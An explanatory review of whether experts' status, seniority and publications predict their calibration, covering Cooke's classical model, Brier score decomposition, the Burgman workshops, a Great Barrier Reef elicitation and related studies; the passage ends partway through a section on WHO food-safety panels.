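# Do experts' status, seniority and publication record predict their calibration?

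## What calibration is and how experts are usually chosen

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who gives 80% intervals for many unknown quantities is well calibrated if about 80% of those intervals contain the true value. Calibration matters most when data are lacking and decision makers rely on experts' estimates, for instance of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level or how many people fall ill from contaminated food. Since the 1970s, nuclear regulators, and later health and environmental agencies, have gathered such estimates through structured expert elicitation, which uses fixed procedures to question experts, record their uncertainty and combine their answers.

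The organiser of an expert elicitation usually has the candidates' CVs, a few recommendations and what the candidates say about themselves, but almost never a record of how their past interval estimates compared with the true values. So the organiser has to assume that experts with a good reputation or a long publication list also judge their uncertainty well. Researchers can test that assumption by asking experts of varying reputation questions with checkable answers.

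### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

Suppose three epidemiologists estimate last year's case counts for the same ten diseases before the official figures come out. Each gives a best guess and an 80% interval for every disease.

| | Typical error of best guess | Typical 80% interval around it | Intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | ±3% | 3 of 10 |
| Expert B | 15% | ±25% | 8 of 10 |
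| Expert C | 50% | ±80% | 8 of 10 |

Accuracy is how close a best guess or a probability comes to what turned out to be true, and Expert A is the most accurate. A is also the most informative, meaning that A's intervals are the narrowest. But A's calibration is very poor, because the intervals should have contained the true value eight times and did so only three times. B and C are equally well calibrated, but C's estimates are almost useless.

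If the organiser wants a single number, A is the better choice for the panel. But risk panels are usually convened to judge how bad things could plausibly get, and for that B is much safer, because A's intervals would have ruled out the true value for seven diseases. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, separate the same three qualities and point out that calibration and informativeness often conflict. A wider interval is more likely to contain the true value but is less informative.

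This distinction matters because many studies cited on experts' calibration measured only what is in the first column of the table.

### Seed questions and the calibration score

Analysts cannot score experts on the target questions, the ones the organiser needs answered, because the answers are unknown. They therefore add seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. A good seed question would be the share in 2015–2018, if the only source is a World Health Organization report due in December.

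General-knowledge questions are not a substitute for questions in the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke (2018) warn in *Expert Elicitation* against asking for facts such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better than anyone else on these questions and their results do not predict how they do in their field.

The best-known way of scoring the answers is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and co-workers developed at Delft from the late 1980s. For each seed question the expert states three quantiles. The 5% quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and the 50% and 95% quantiles work likewise. Three quantiles cut the possible values into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should, over many questions, land in those bins in the shares

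p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts where the true values of the N seed questions actually fell and writes the observed shares as s. The gap between the two sets of shares is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

which is zero when they agree and grows as they diverge. For a calibrated expert answering unrelated questions, the quantity 2N·I roughly follows a standard distribution, the chi-squared with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that a chi-squared variable exceeds the expert's own 2N·I. In other words it is a p-value: the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, look at least this bad. Higher is better.

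Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and the true values fall into the four bins with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Each outer bin adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 to I, and each inner bin adds 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. I is then about 0.044 and 2N·I about 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. No expert can score higher with ten questions, because perfect agreement would require half a true value in each outer bin.

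If the counts are instead 3, 2, 2 and 3, six of the ten true values fall outside the expert's 90% intervals. I rises to 0.75 and 2N·I to 15.0, and the score drops to 0.0018. (Hanea and Nane put the score for these counts on the order of 0.01, but that doesn't match the formula.) Colson and Cooke offer a rougher check that needs no logarithms. If an expert's 90% intervals are sound, the chance that three or more of ten true values fall outside them is 0.07, compared with 0.01 for four or more and 0.002 for five or more.

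The calibration score does not reward accuracy and can even fall because of it. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical intervals on ten questions, but one of them had four medians that exactly matched the truth. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because an exact match counts towards the bin below the median. Hanea and Nane conclude that small differences in the score mean little, and that any score above a threshold such as 0.05 can be treated as good calibration.

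Excessive caution also lowers the calibration score only a little when there are few questions. An expert whose ten intervals all contain the truth, with five true values on each side of the median, still gets 0.55 by the formula. This is why the classical model multiplies the calibration score by a second score for informativeness. If the unknown is a proportion, a range of 0.05 to 0.10 gets a higher informativeness score than a range of 0.03 to 0.90. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so calibration still dominates the product.

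Experts' calibration scores vary by orders of magnitude. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional elicitations run from 2006 to early 2015. If all the experts had been calibrated, about 95% should have scored above 0.05. Only 87 of 320 did, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 panels and 530 experts, and again about three-quarters scored below 0.05.

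Some of this miscalibration may be an artefact of the test. The chi-squared approximation is poor at ten questions, and it assumes that the questions are unrelated, whereas organisers often ask for the same indicator in several regions or years. One surprise can then count against an expert on many questions at once. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that should have failed 5%. Calleo also estimated that in three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. A correction of that size would raise a score of 0.0001 to something like 0.005, which is still a clear failure. So the count of miscalibrated experts is probably too high, but miscalibration still appears to be widespread.

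If the differences between experts were mostly noise, nothing on a CV could predict them. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel, and scoring the resulting imaginary experts. If fatigue or luck explained the differences, real panels should look like shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the members' average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled versions, where chance would produce two or three such panels. They guess that noise alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of panels. In the rest, some people quantify uncertainty consistently better than their colleagues, at least over the questions of a single elicitation, so there are real differences that reputation could predict.

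### Why a Brier score is not a calibration score

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask for probabilities of events, and the usual measure there is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for something that happens earns 0.09. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles these figures.)

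An average Brier score mixes several things together. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, set out the standard way of taking it apart:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

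Winkler and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who says 20% every day in a place where it rains on 20% of days. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but worthless, because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Their Brier score is 0.16, all of it from the uncertainty component. A rival who said 60% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one would be miscalibrated, since it would always rain after a 60% forecast and never after a 10% forecast. Yet the rival would score 0.04, a quarter of the first forecaster's score (lower is better), because the forecasts would separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly.

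A high rank in a forecasting tournament is therefore evidence of accuracy, of which calibration is one part. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that if two people have the same average score and one is better calibrated, the other must be better at discrimination. Separating calibration from discrimination is harder in a tournament than in weather forecasting, because the standard method needs a run of similar events, and a geopolitical tournament may ask about elections, epidemics and share prices in the same month. Merkle and Hartman devised a resampling method to deal with this mix of topics.

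### What organisers go by

Elicitation manuals describe fairly openly how experts are chosen for panels. Winkler and colleagues first list publications, research findings, degrees, positions held and awards, then reputation among scientists, followed by availability, a grasp of the general problem, impartiality and a spread of viewpoints across the panel. Reputation includes what others know of the nominee's ability to give the required judgments. This is the closest the list comes to calibration, but it still relies on what other people say about the nominee.

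Other fields choose experts in much the same way. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang report in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes* that organisers of a large European and American study of nuclear accident consequences nominated experts based on publications, recommendations and experience with earlier studies. In the health applications covered by the review *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, experts were most often recruited for their specialist knowledge and clinical experience, but also for peer recognition and research experience. Hemming and colleagues add self-rating, where candidates say how expert they are. Organisers of AI risk panels also have to choose among such criteria. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, a guide for people who run rare-disease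 trials, suggests using years of practice, number of cases treated or papers on the topic, but cautions that all of these can be poor proxies for good judgement in an elicitation.

Such lists rest on an assumption that Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, call the social expectation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that society, and experts themselves, expect more experienced, better qualified and more highly regarded experts to be better at estimating facts in their field. The researchers used it to predict that people's ratings of themselves would agree with their peers' ratings of them, that peer ratings would increase with experience, publications and qualifications, and that the people rated highest by their peers would perform best on questions with known answers.

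Only the last prediction is about performance. The other two could hold perfectly in a profession where everybody agrees on who the leading figures are, even if those figures perform no better than the rest, so agreement about status is not evidence that status predicts performance. As worded, the hypothesis is about estimating facts, so Burgman and colleagues scored best guesses in the six workshops they ran to test it. The claim that highly regarded people also know how far to trust their own estimates needs a separate test.

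### Knowing a subject and putting it into probabilities

There is reason to doubt the further claim. Winkler and colleagues observed that experts in fields such as geology or medicine may have no practice in expressing beliefs as probability distributions, and may not see why anyone wants them to. Hemming and colleagues divide what a panel member needs into substantive expertise (knowledge of the subject), adaptive expertise (the ability to apply that knowledge in new circumstances) and normative expertise (the ability to express that knowledge, and its limits, in numbers and probabilities). Publications, rank and years in post are mainly evidence of substantive expertise.

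*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* favours recruiting people with substantive knowledge over people with training in probability, and there is a sensible case for that. A statistician who knows nothing about the disease can at best give honest but vague estimates, like Expert C. Training before an elicitation can also teach subject experts some of the skill they lack, since practice seems to improve people's probability judgements, but it can't give a statistician twenty years of experience in field biology.

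But experts who know their subject well and were selected in the same way can still differ widely in calibration. Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine specialists on the North American Great Lakes. The organisers found all nine through the scientific literature and the recommendations of senior researchers, and all had extensive knowledge of the subject. They answered the same thirteen seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The questions covered only five kinds of quantity, so Calleo's warning about related questions probably applies, and the lowest scores may understate those experts' calibration.

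## Six workshops that compared reputation with accuracy

Burgman and colleagues tested the social expectation hypothesis on 123 life scientists at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand between February and December 2010. The participants worked in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, ecology and conservation biology. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, and nobody attended more than one. The organisers had chosen people with relevant experience and training, but some had no publications and less than a year in the field, while others had 50 years of experience or 270 publications. This variation helps the test, because status can only predict performance if participants differ in status.

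### How a workshop ran

Participants first filled in a survey about their training, experience and publications, and each briefly told the others about their career. Everyone then privately rated themselves and every other participant on an 11-point scale, from 0 for no expertise to 10 for highly expert. The researchers told them to base the ratings on how well they expected each person to do on test questions about the workshop's topic. A participant's status was the average rating the others gave them. Participants could therefore give a famous professor a low rating if they thought the professor was out of touch, which makes this a fairer test of reputation than a measure of general prestige would have been.

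The researchers took the test's five to ten factual questions from unpublished experimental results, regulatory databases and similar sources. For each question, participants wrote down the lowest realistic value, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they were (between 50% and 100%) that the truth lay between the two limits. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that asking for the limits first makes people consider the evidence for extreme values before they settle on a best guess. They add that confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would imply that the truth probably lies outside the participant's own limits, which people rarely believe.

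Software then converted everyone's limits to 80% intervals and displayed the whole group's estimates side by side. A facilitator led a discussion of each question, in which participants could settle what the words meant, bring in evidence and challenge each other. Afterwards everyone answered again in private. (In workshops 2 and 3, half the participants saw the other estimates but did not discuss them. Leaving them out made no important difference to the results.)

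The procedure later developed into the IDEA protocol, which AI risk researchers now also use. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it to examine how AI systems' benchmark results should change estimates of the risk from cyberattacks.

### How the researchers measured error

Answers about frog numbers and answers about infection rates need a common scale before anyone can average their errors. Burgman and colleagues placed every answer to a question on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 was the lowest value in the group and 1 the highest, with the true value counted among them. If r is an expert's best guess on this scale and x is the truth, the expert's average log-ratio error over N questions is

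ALRE = (1/N) Σ |log₁₀((xᵢ + 1) / (rᵢ + 1))|.

A perfect score is 0, and the largest possible error on one question is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30.

Suppose the true value is 200 and the group's answers run from 100 to 500. On the new scale the truth is 0.25 and a guess of 300 is 0.5, so the error is log₁₀(1.5/1.25) = 0.08. A guess of 500 has an error of 0.20.

The rescaling was meant to stop one wild answer from dominating a person's average. But a wild answer also shrinks everybody else's rescaled errors on that question. If one more participant had answered 50,000, the guesses of 300 and 500 would both have errors below 0.003, so the question would hardly distinguish between them.

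The formula also penalises overestimates more than underestimates. With a true value of 200 and answers running from 20 to 2,000, the guess of 2,000 has an error of 0.26 and the guess of 20 an error of only 0.04. Burgman and colleagues write that a guess ten times too high counts as much as one ten times too low, which is true of a plain log ratio but not after the rescaling. There is no obvious reason why either quirk should favour people of high or low status, but both probably make the scores a noisier measure of accuracy, and noise tends to weaken correlations.

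### Whom the participants rated highly

Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94 across the six workshops and 0.85 for all participants together. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than others rated them, though the gap was smaller among those with high status. Agreement was high even in workshops 1 and 5 (0.68 and 0.85), where participants based their ratings on introductions of about a minute.

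Peer ratings correlated with years of experience in every workshop, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation with number of publications ranged from −0.12 to 0.59 and was significant in only two workshops. The correlation with qualifications ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 and was also significant in only two. Burgman and colleagues attribute the weak correlations with qualifications in workshops 2 and 3 to everyone there having a relevant postgraduate qualification. The results support a strong association only with experience, although they conclude that peer ratings are also strongly associated with qualifications and track record.

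The highest correlation with years of experience, 0.84, came from workshop 5, one of the two with only the short introductions. People who know little else about each other seem to judge mainly by length of career. This would also explain why self-ratings and peer ratings agree so well, since everyone is judging from the same short CV. Self-ratings would then mostly repeat candidates' reputations, so an organiser shouldn't treat them as independent evidence of expertise.

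### Did the highly rated people make smaller errors?

The table gives the correlation between peer rating and error in each workshop. A negative correlation means that people with higher status came closer to the truth.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion | Size needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
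| 2. Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| 3. Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 | 0.55 |
| 4. Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| 5. Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| 6. Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 | 0.53 |

The participant counts add up to 117, not 123, because the correlations for the weed ecologists cover only 14 of the 20 who attended.

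The correlation changed most in Workshop 3. Before the discussion, the highly rated frog ecologists did slightly worse than the others. (Burgman and colleagues describe this correlation of 0.19 in their text as a link between reputation and better performance, but according to the note to their table it means the reverse.) After the discussion they did better, because several of the most experienced participants greatly improved their answers once they had clarified the questions and considered other opinions. With only 13 people in the group, a few individuals can change the sign of the correlation.

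None of the twelve correlations was significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that qualifications, track records and experience are often poor guides to how experts perform. Burgman later made stronger statements, which also draw on other research, including studies of geopolitical forecasting. In *What leads experts astray?*, a book chapter, Burgman (2015) wrote that in many situations organisers would do just as well to draw names out of a hat. In *Experts Only*, a University of Cambridge press release, Burgman said, "Qualifications and experience don't help to tell them apart." *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* is more cautious and describes the results across studies as mixed.

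The workshops on their own can't show that reputation and accuracy are unrelated, because the groups were too small. According to Palomar College's *Critical values for Pearson’s Correlation table (r table)*, a correlation among 20 people must be larger than 0.444 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. In workshop 5 the correlation after discussion was −0.441, just short of that threshold. A psychology textbook from James Cook University explains that a non-significant result means "there is not enough evidence to conclude a relationship exists", which is much weaker than concluding that none exists.

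A rough power calculation suggests that a workshop with 20 participants would get a significant result only about 13% of the time if the true correlation were −0.2. The probability that all six workshops would find no significant correlation before the discussion is then about 43%. It falls to about 19% for a true correlation of −0.3 and below 1% for −0.5. The workshops are therefore good evidence against a strong link between status and accuracy, but they do little to rule out a weak one.

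### Pooling the six workshops

Combining the workshops gives a better estimate. Burgman and colleagues did not do this, but their table contains all the numbers needed for the calculation here.

Raw correlations are awkward to average because their sampling error depends on the size of the true correlation. The usual remedy is Fisher's transformation, which turns each correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

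The standard error of z is approximately 1/√(n − 3) for a group of n people, whatever the true correlation is. Each workshop therefore gets a weight of n − 3.

| Workshop | r before discussion | z | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.391 | −0.413 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 0.218 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 10 |
| 4 | −0.360 | −0.377 | 22 |
| 5 | −0.305 | −0.315 | 17 |
| 6 | −0.367 | −0.385 | 11 |

The weights add up to 99, and the weighted mean of z is −0.190, with a standard error of 1/√99 = 0.1005. The 95% interval is therefore −0.190 ± 1.96 × 0.1005, or −0.387 to 0.007. Converted back to a correlation, the pooled estimate is −0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.01.

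The interval only just includes zero, and nearly all of it lies on the side that the social expectation hypothesis predicts. The data therefore fit a weak link between status and accuracy better than no link, but they don't rule out the latter. This estimate assumes that the true correlation is the same in all six workshops. Allowing it to differ leaves the estimate at −0.19 but widens the interval to about −0.40 to 0.05. The correlations after discussion pool to a similar value, −0.18, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.01, but they add little evidence because the same people were answering the same questions again after hearing each other's views.

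If ratings and errors are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.19 means that the higher-rated of two random participants would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. At the favourable end of the interval, −0.37, the figure would be about 62%. Choosing at random would give 50%. An organiser who relies on reputation is therefore probably doing only slightly better than chance, and much worse than people in the workshops expected of each other. Ratings may be somewhat more strongly correlated with participants' underlying accuracy than with their scores, because an average over five to ten questions is an unreliable measure of accuracy.

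### Calibration, years and publications

The researchers scored only the participants' best guesses, so the workshops did not test whether status predicts calibration. They could also have scored calibration from the participants' limits and confidence levels, but the scores would have been crude with so few questions. In workshop 4, each participant answered five questions, and even a perfectly calibrated person giving 80% intervals would have missed the truth on two or more of them about a quarter of the time. Hemming and colleagues later scored both calibration and accuracy in their study of the Great Barrier Reef.

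Burgman and colleagues conclude that publication record and years of experience are "unreliable predictors of accuracy", but they report correlations with error only for peer ratings. They recorded everyone's years of experience and publications, so they could have reported the same correlations for these. The reader has to infer that because ratings rise with experience but hardly predict error, experience hardly predicts error either.

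This inference is weaker than it sounds. If peer rating correlates at 0.6 with years of experience, which is typical of the workshops, and at −0.19 with error, the correlation between years and error could mathematically be anything from −0.90 to 0.67. Values near either end are very unlikely in practice, but the published figures are compatible with a moderate link between experience and accuracy. The inference is even weaker for publications, because peer ratings correlated significantly with them in only two workshops.

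### The group average and the highest-rated person

Discussion substantially improved participants' average accuracy in all six workshops. Burgman and colleagues compared each group's average estimates with those of the person the others had rated highest. In five workshops, the group average was about as accurate as that person or more accurate. The exception was workshop 5, where the highest-rated person was the second most accurate participant and slightly more accurate than the group average.

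The researchers compared the group average from after the discussion with what appear to be the highest-rated person's answers from before it. Part of the group's advantage may therefore come from the discussion, which could also have helped the highest-rated person.

The group average's greater accuracy also doesn't show that the highest-rated person was a bad choice among individuals. When some people guess too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel, so the average is usually closer to the truth than most members are, whatever their reputation. The finding still matters to an organiser who can convene a panel, because relying on the most eminent member alone would usually gain nothing, even if eminence predicted accuracy moderately well.

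Burgman and colleagues recommend that organisers of technical decisions routinely use broadly defined groups of experts, structured questions and feedback. They also recommend selecting panels through a formal, transparent process based on more than the traditional markers of expertise. Hemming and colleagues adopt much of this in their guide. They accept that publications, experience and peer recommendations can help an organiser find candidates, but their main requirement is that a candidate can understand the questions. They suggest panels of about 10 to 20 people who differ in age, background and specialisation.

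Burgman and colleagues' most demanding recommendation is to test experts, which they consider the only way to identify the accurate ones. The workshops support this less directly than they support discussion and averaging. Each group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but when 20 people answer six questions, somebody is likely to look consistent by luck. Nobody came to a second workshop, so the researchers couldn't check whether people who did well on one set of questions would do well on another.

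Burgman and colleagues suggest that organisers of such tests draw seed questions from unpublished data, earlier case studies or figures from other places. They also asked how organisers could overcome experts' reluctance to be tested, though in their own workshops only one of 124 participants refused to have their estimates discussed by the group and used by the researchers. They caution that experts in other cultures and disciplines may be less willing.

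## Elicitation studies that scored calibration against experts' backgrounds

Burgman and colleagues' workshops left open whether highly regarded experts know how far to trust their own best guesses. To find out, researchers have to score people's intervals as well as their best guesses, then compare the scores with each person's background. Few elicitation studies have done both, but Hemming, Burgman and colleagues did in a study of the Great Barrier Reef.

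### The Great Barrier Reef study

In March 2016, 76 participants answered 14 questions about what monitoring programmes would soon record on the reef. Half concerned living things, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and half concerned physical conditions, such as the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. Nobody could look up the answers, which the researchers received between May and October. The method for counting stranded turtles changed during the study, so the researchers could score only 13 questions.

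Most participants were ecologists, but the group also included epidemiologists, fisheries managers and specialists in decision science. They answered by email, discussed the questions in eight randomly formed groups and could then revise their answers. The researchers used the initial answers for the comparisons with background.

Participants answered in the same format as in the earlier workshops, and the researchers scaled their limits proportionally to get 80% intervals. Suppose someone's best guess is 10, with limits of 6 and 16 and a confidence of 50%. Multiplying each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/50 = 1.6 gives an interval from 3.6 to 19.6.

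The calibration score was the share of converted intervals that contained the truth, unlike the classical model's score, which is a p-value. A perfect score is 0.80, and each question is worth 0.077. Participants saw their converted intervals only after the first round, so the scores used for the comparisons partly reflect a conversion they had no chance to correct. Accuracy was the same log-ratio error as in the workshops, and informativeness was the average width of a person's intervals relative to the range of everyone's answers.

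The median participant's intervals contained the truth on 9 of the 13 questions (69%), so participants were overconfident overall, but not dramatically.

### Which backgrounds went with better calibration

| Marker | People compared | Difference in calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 41 Professor or Doctor, 34 other | None clear |
| Age | Five age bands of 6 to 28 people | None clear |
| Affiliation | 33 university, 25 government, 18 other | None clear |
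| Earlier request for advice on the reef | 55 yes, 21 no | None clear |
| Route of recruitment | Five routes, 5 to 30 people each | None clear |
| Nationality | 38 Australian, 30 other | None clear |
| Any publication or technical report | 54 yes, 22 no | Published people better by 0.154 |
| Number of publications | All participants | No relationship |
| Peer nomination | 13 "experts", 6 "novices" | Inconclusive |
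| Gender | 40 men, 36 women | Women better by 0.19 |
| Self-rating, years of experience | All participants | Compared with accuracy only |

Hemming and colleagues treated a difference between two groups as clear if the approximate 95% intervals around their medians did not overlap. In the standard formula, the interval extends 1.58 × IQR/√n either side of the median, where n is the number of people in the group and IQR is the range of the middle half of their scores. The published figures imply an IQR of about 0.23 (three questions) among the women. If scores in the other groups were similarly spread, the medians for people with and without the title of Professor or Doctor would have to differ by about 0.12 (between one and two questions) to count as clearly different. The medians for the eight youngest and six oldest participants would have to differ by about 0.28 (almost four questions).

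The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people with doctorates are not much better calibrated than people without them, but it provides almost no evidence about age. Its comparison of titles also provides little evidence about seniority, because it groups new PhDs with full professors.

A little evidence on age comes from outside elicitation studies. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that older people were more certain of being right, especially when they stated probabilities. The pattern did not appear when people gave confidence intervals or quantiles, the formats elicitation panels usually ask for.

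Having a publication was the only traditional marker of expertise associated with better calibration. The median difference between people with and without one was 0.154, or two of the 13 questions. (Hemming and colleagues equate it with one question, but elsewhere they give 0.077 as the value of one.) The number of publications made no difference. One possible explanation is that the people without publications rarely worked with this kind of data, while publishing more papers after the first added no further benefit. Most organisers choose among candidates who have all published something, and the study gives them no reason to prefer those with more publications.

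Published participants' advantage could also be a coincidence. Hemming and colleagues compared groups on three scores for each of nine traits, making 27 comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of producing a spurious difference, there would be a 75% chance of at least one. The real risk is probably lower, because the overlap rule is stricter than a 5% test and the three scores are related. Still, one modest difference among so many comparisons is weak evidence of a real advantage.

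### Self-ratings, years of experience and nominations

Participants rated their own expertise from 0 to 10 on five topics. Self-ratings tend to rise with career length, so the researchers tied the scale to what people knew and did. For example, a 5 meant relevant experience through work, study or hobbies, and a 10 meant regularly collecting data or giving advice on the topic. The ratings still rose with years of experience.

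The five rank correlations between self-rating and error on the same topic were all negative, ranging from −0.01 to −0.17, so people who rated themselves higher tended to make smaller errors. None of the correlations was significant, and Hemming and colleagues report no important correlation for years of experience either. But the largest of the five was close to the pooled −0.19 for peer ratings in the earlier workshops. The results are about as consistent with a very weak link as with no link. The accuracy scores were also very noisy, since two of the topics had only one question each.

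The researchers didn't compare calibration with self-ratings or years of experience. A topic-by-topic comparison would have been nearly pointless, because an interval for a single question either contains the truth or doesn't. But they could have compared years of experience with each person's score over all 13 questions, which would have been more useful to organisers than several of the comparisons they did make.

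Hemming and colleagues also asked everyone to nominate three experts on the reef and three "novices", meaning people who would not normally count as experts but might have some insight. Thirteen nominated experts and six novices took part. The novices seemed slightly more overconfident and less accurate, but the two groups' results overlapped a lot and six novices are too few to support a conclusion.

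The most accurate and best-calibrated participants had no nominations from their peers. This is only weak evidence against peer nomination, because 57 of the 76 participants had none. If nominations were unrelated to performance, the best participant would still be one of those 57 three times out of four.

### The difference between men and women

The clearest difference in the study, which the researchers had not expected, was between men and women. The median man's intervals contained 61% of the true values (approximate 95% interval 58–65%), and the median woman's contained 81% (75–87%). The gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the number of comparisons. Women's intervals were wider by about 5% of the range of all answers, which probably explains part of the gap, but their best guesses were also slightly more accurate.

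Gender may affect who gets status. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, and 37 men and 31 women as novices. An organiser who relied on these nominations would have drawn mostly on men, the group with the poorer calibration. Hemming and colleagues had no figures for the share of women in marine ecology, so they couldn't tell whether the nominations reflected bias or who works in the field.

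They also considered the theory that overconfidence helps people gain status. If this effect were strong here, the nominated experts should have been more overconfident than the nominated novices, but the experts were slightly less overconfident.

The result may not hold for other questions. On easier ones, both groups would have captured more of the true values, and the men might have come close to 80% while the women exceeded it. Other research has also found men more overconfident on average, but this study alone can't show how large the difference is among experts in general.

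### Ecology students, the public and schoolteachers

In *Evaluating the accuracy and calibration of expert predictions under uncertainty*, McBride, Fidler and Burgman (2012) showed ecologists and students the introductions and methods of papers not yet in print and asked them to predict the results. The ecologists' 80% intervals contained the truth only 49–65% of the time, compared with 76% for the students', but the ecologists' best guesses were more accurate on average. The researchers found no consistent relationship between performance and years of experience, publication record or self-rated expertise.

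In this comparison, the ecologists were more accurate than the students but worse calibrated. A study that scored only best guesses would have missed the difference in calibration. The students may have given wider intervals because they were aware of how little they knew, while the ecologists may have overestimated how much their knowledge narrowed the possibilities.

By contrast, expertise went with better calibration in a survey early in the COVID-19 pandemic, although the experts were still poorly calibrated. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), experts gave four ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 75% of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside. Members of the public, including those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, were less accurate and even more overconfident.

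The two studies are compatible if some knowledge of a field helps people see how uncertain it is, but further expertise doesn't help much. Ecology students have that basic knowledge of their field, and most of the public lacks it in epidemiology. The COVID-19 result is also weak evidence, because all four ranges concerned the same epidemic. Deaths and infections were much higher than most experts had predicted, so one misjudgement could make several answers wrong.

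Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021), in *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, treated senior staff of English primary schools as experts on how many close contacts pupils and teachers have in a day. Twenty-seven of them answered seven seed questions, and the researchers scored their answers with the classical model. The researchers judged the group to be collectively as strong as many other expert groups. Fewer of the school staff had extremely low calibration scores than members of a medical panel of the same size.

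The teachers' individual scores only partly support this judgement. Three of the 27 (11%) did well, scoring above 0.05, compared with about a quarter of experts in the professional panels that Cooke and co-workers analysed. But only three did very badly, scoring below 0.0001, compared with about a third of experts in Colson and Cooke's review.

The short test helps explain the lack of terrible scores, because the same share of misses produces a lower score when there are more questions. With seven questions, the lowest possible score is about four in a billion, which an expert gets when all seven true values fall outside their intervals on the same side, as happened to one teacher.

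A score from seven questions is crude, as the ranking of the best teachers also shows. The formula implies that the two teachers tied for first, at 0.182, each had two true values outside their 90% intervals. The next teacher, at 0.142, had none outside, but six of the seven true values were on the same side of that teacher's medians.

Sparks and colleagues write that one cannot tell from professional standing who will be best at assessing uncertainty. Their study did not test this, and the panel would have been poorly suited to it because all the teachers held positions of seniority or authority. The teachers' results do show that people outside the usual pool of scientific advisers can score within the normal range for professional panels when the questions come from their own work.

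### The panels on contaminated food and water

Careful selection by reputation and experience did not produce well-calibrated experts in an elicitation that the World Health Organization (WHO) ran in 2013–2014. The elicitation was meant to estimate how much disease comes from food rather than from water, animals or other people. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers asked known specialists to nominate others until the pool was large enough. Reviewers then read the CVs and chose experts by education, positions held, years of experience and region. They did not select on publications alone, because this would have excluded field workers and food-safety professionals in developing countries.

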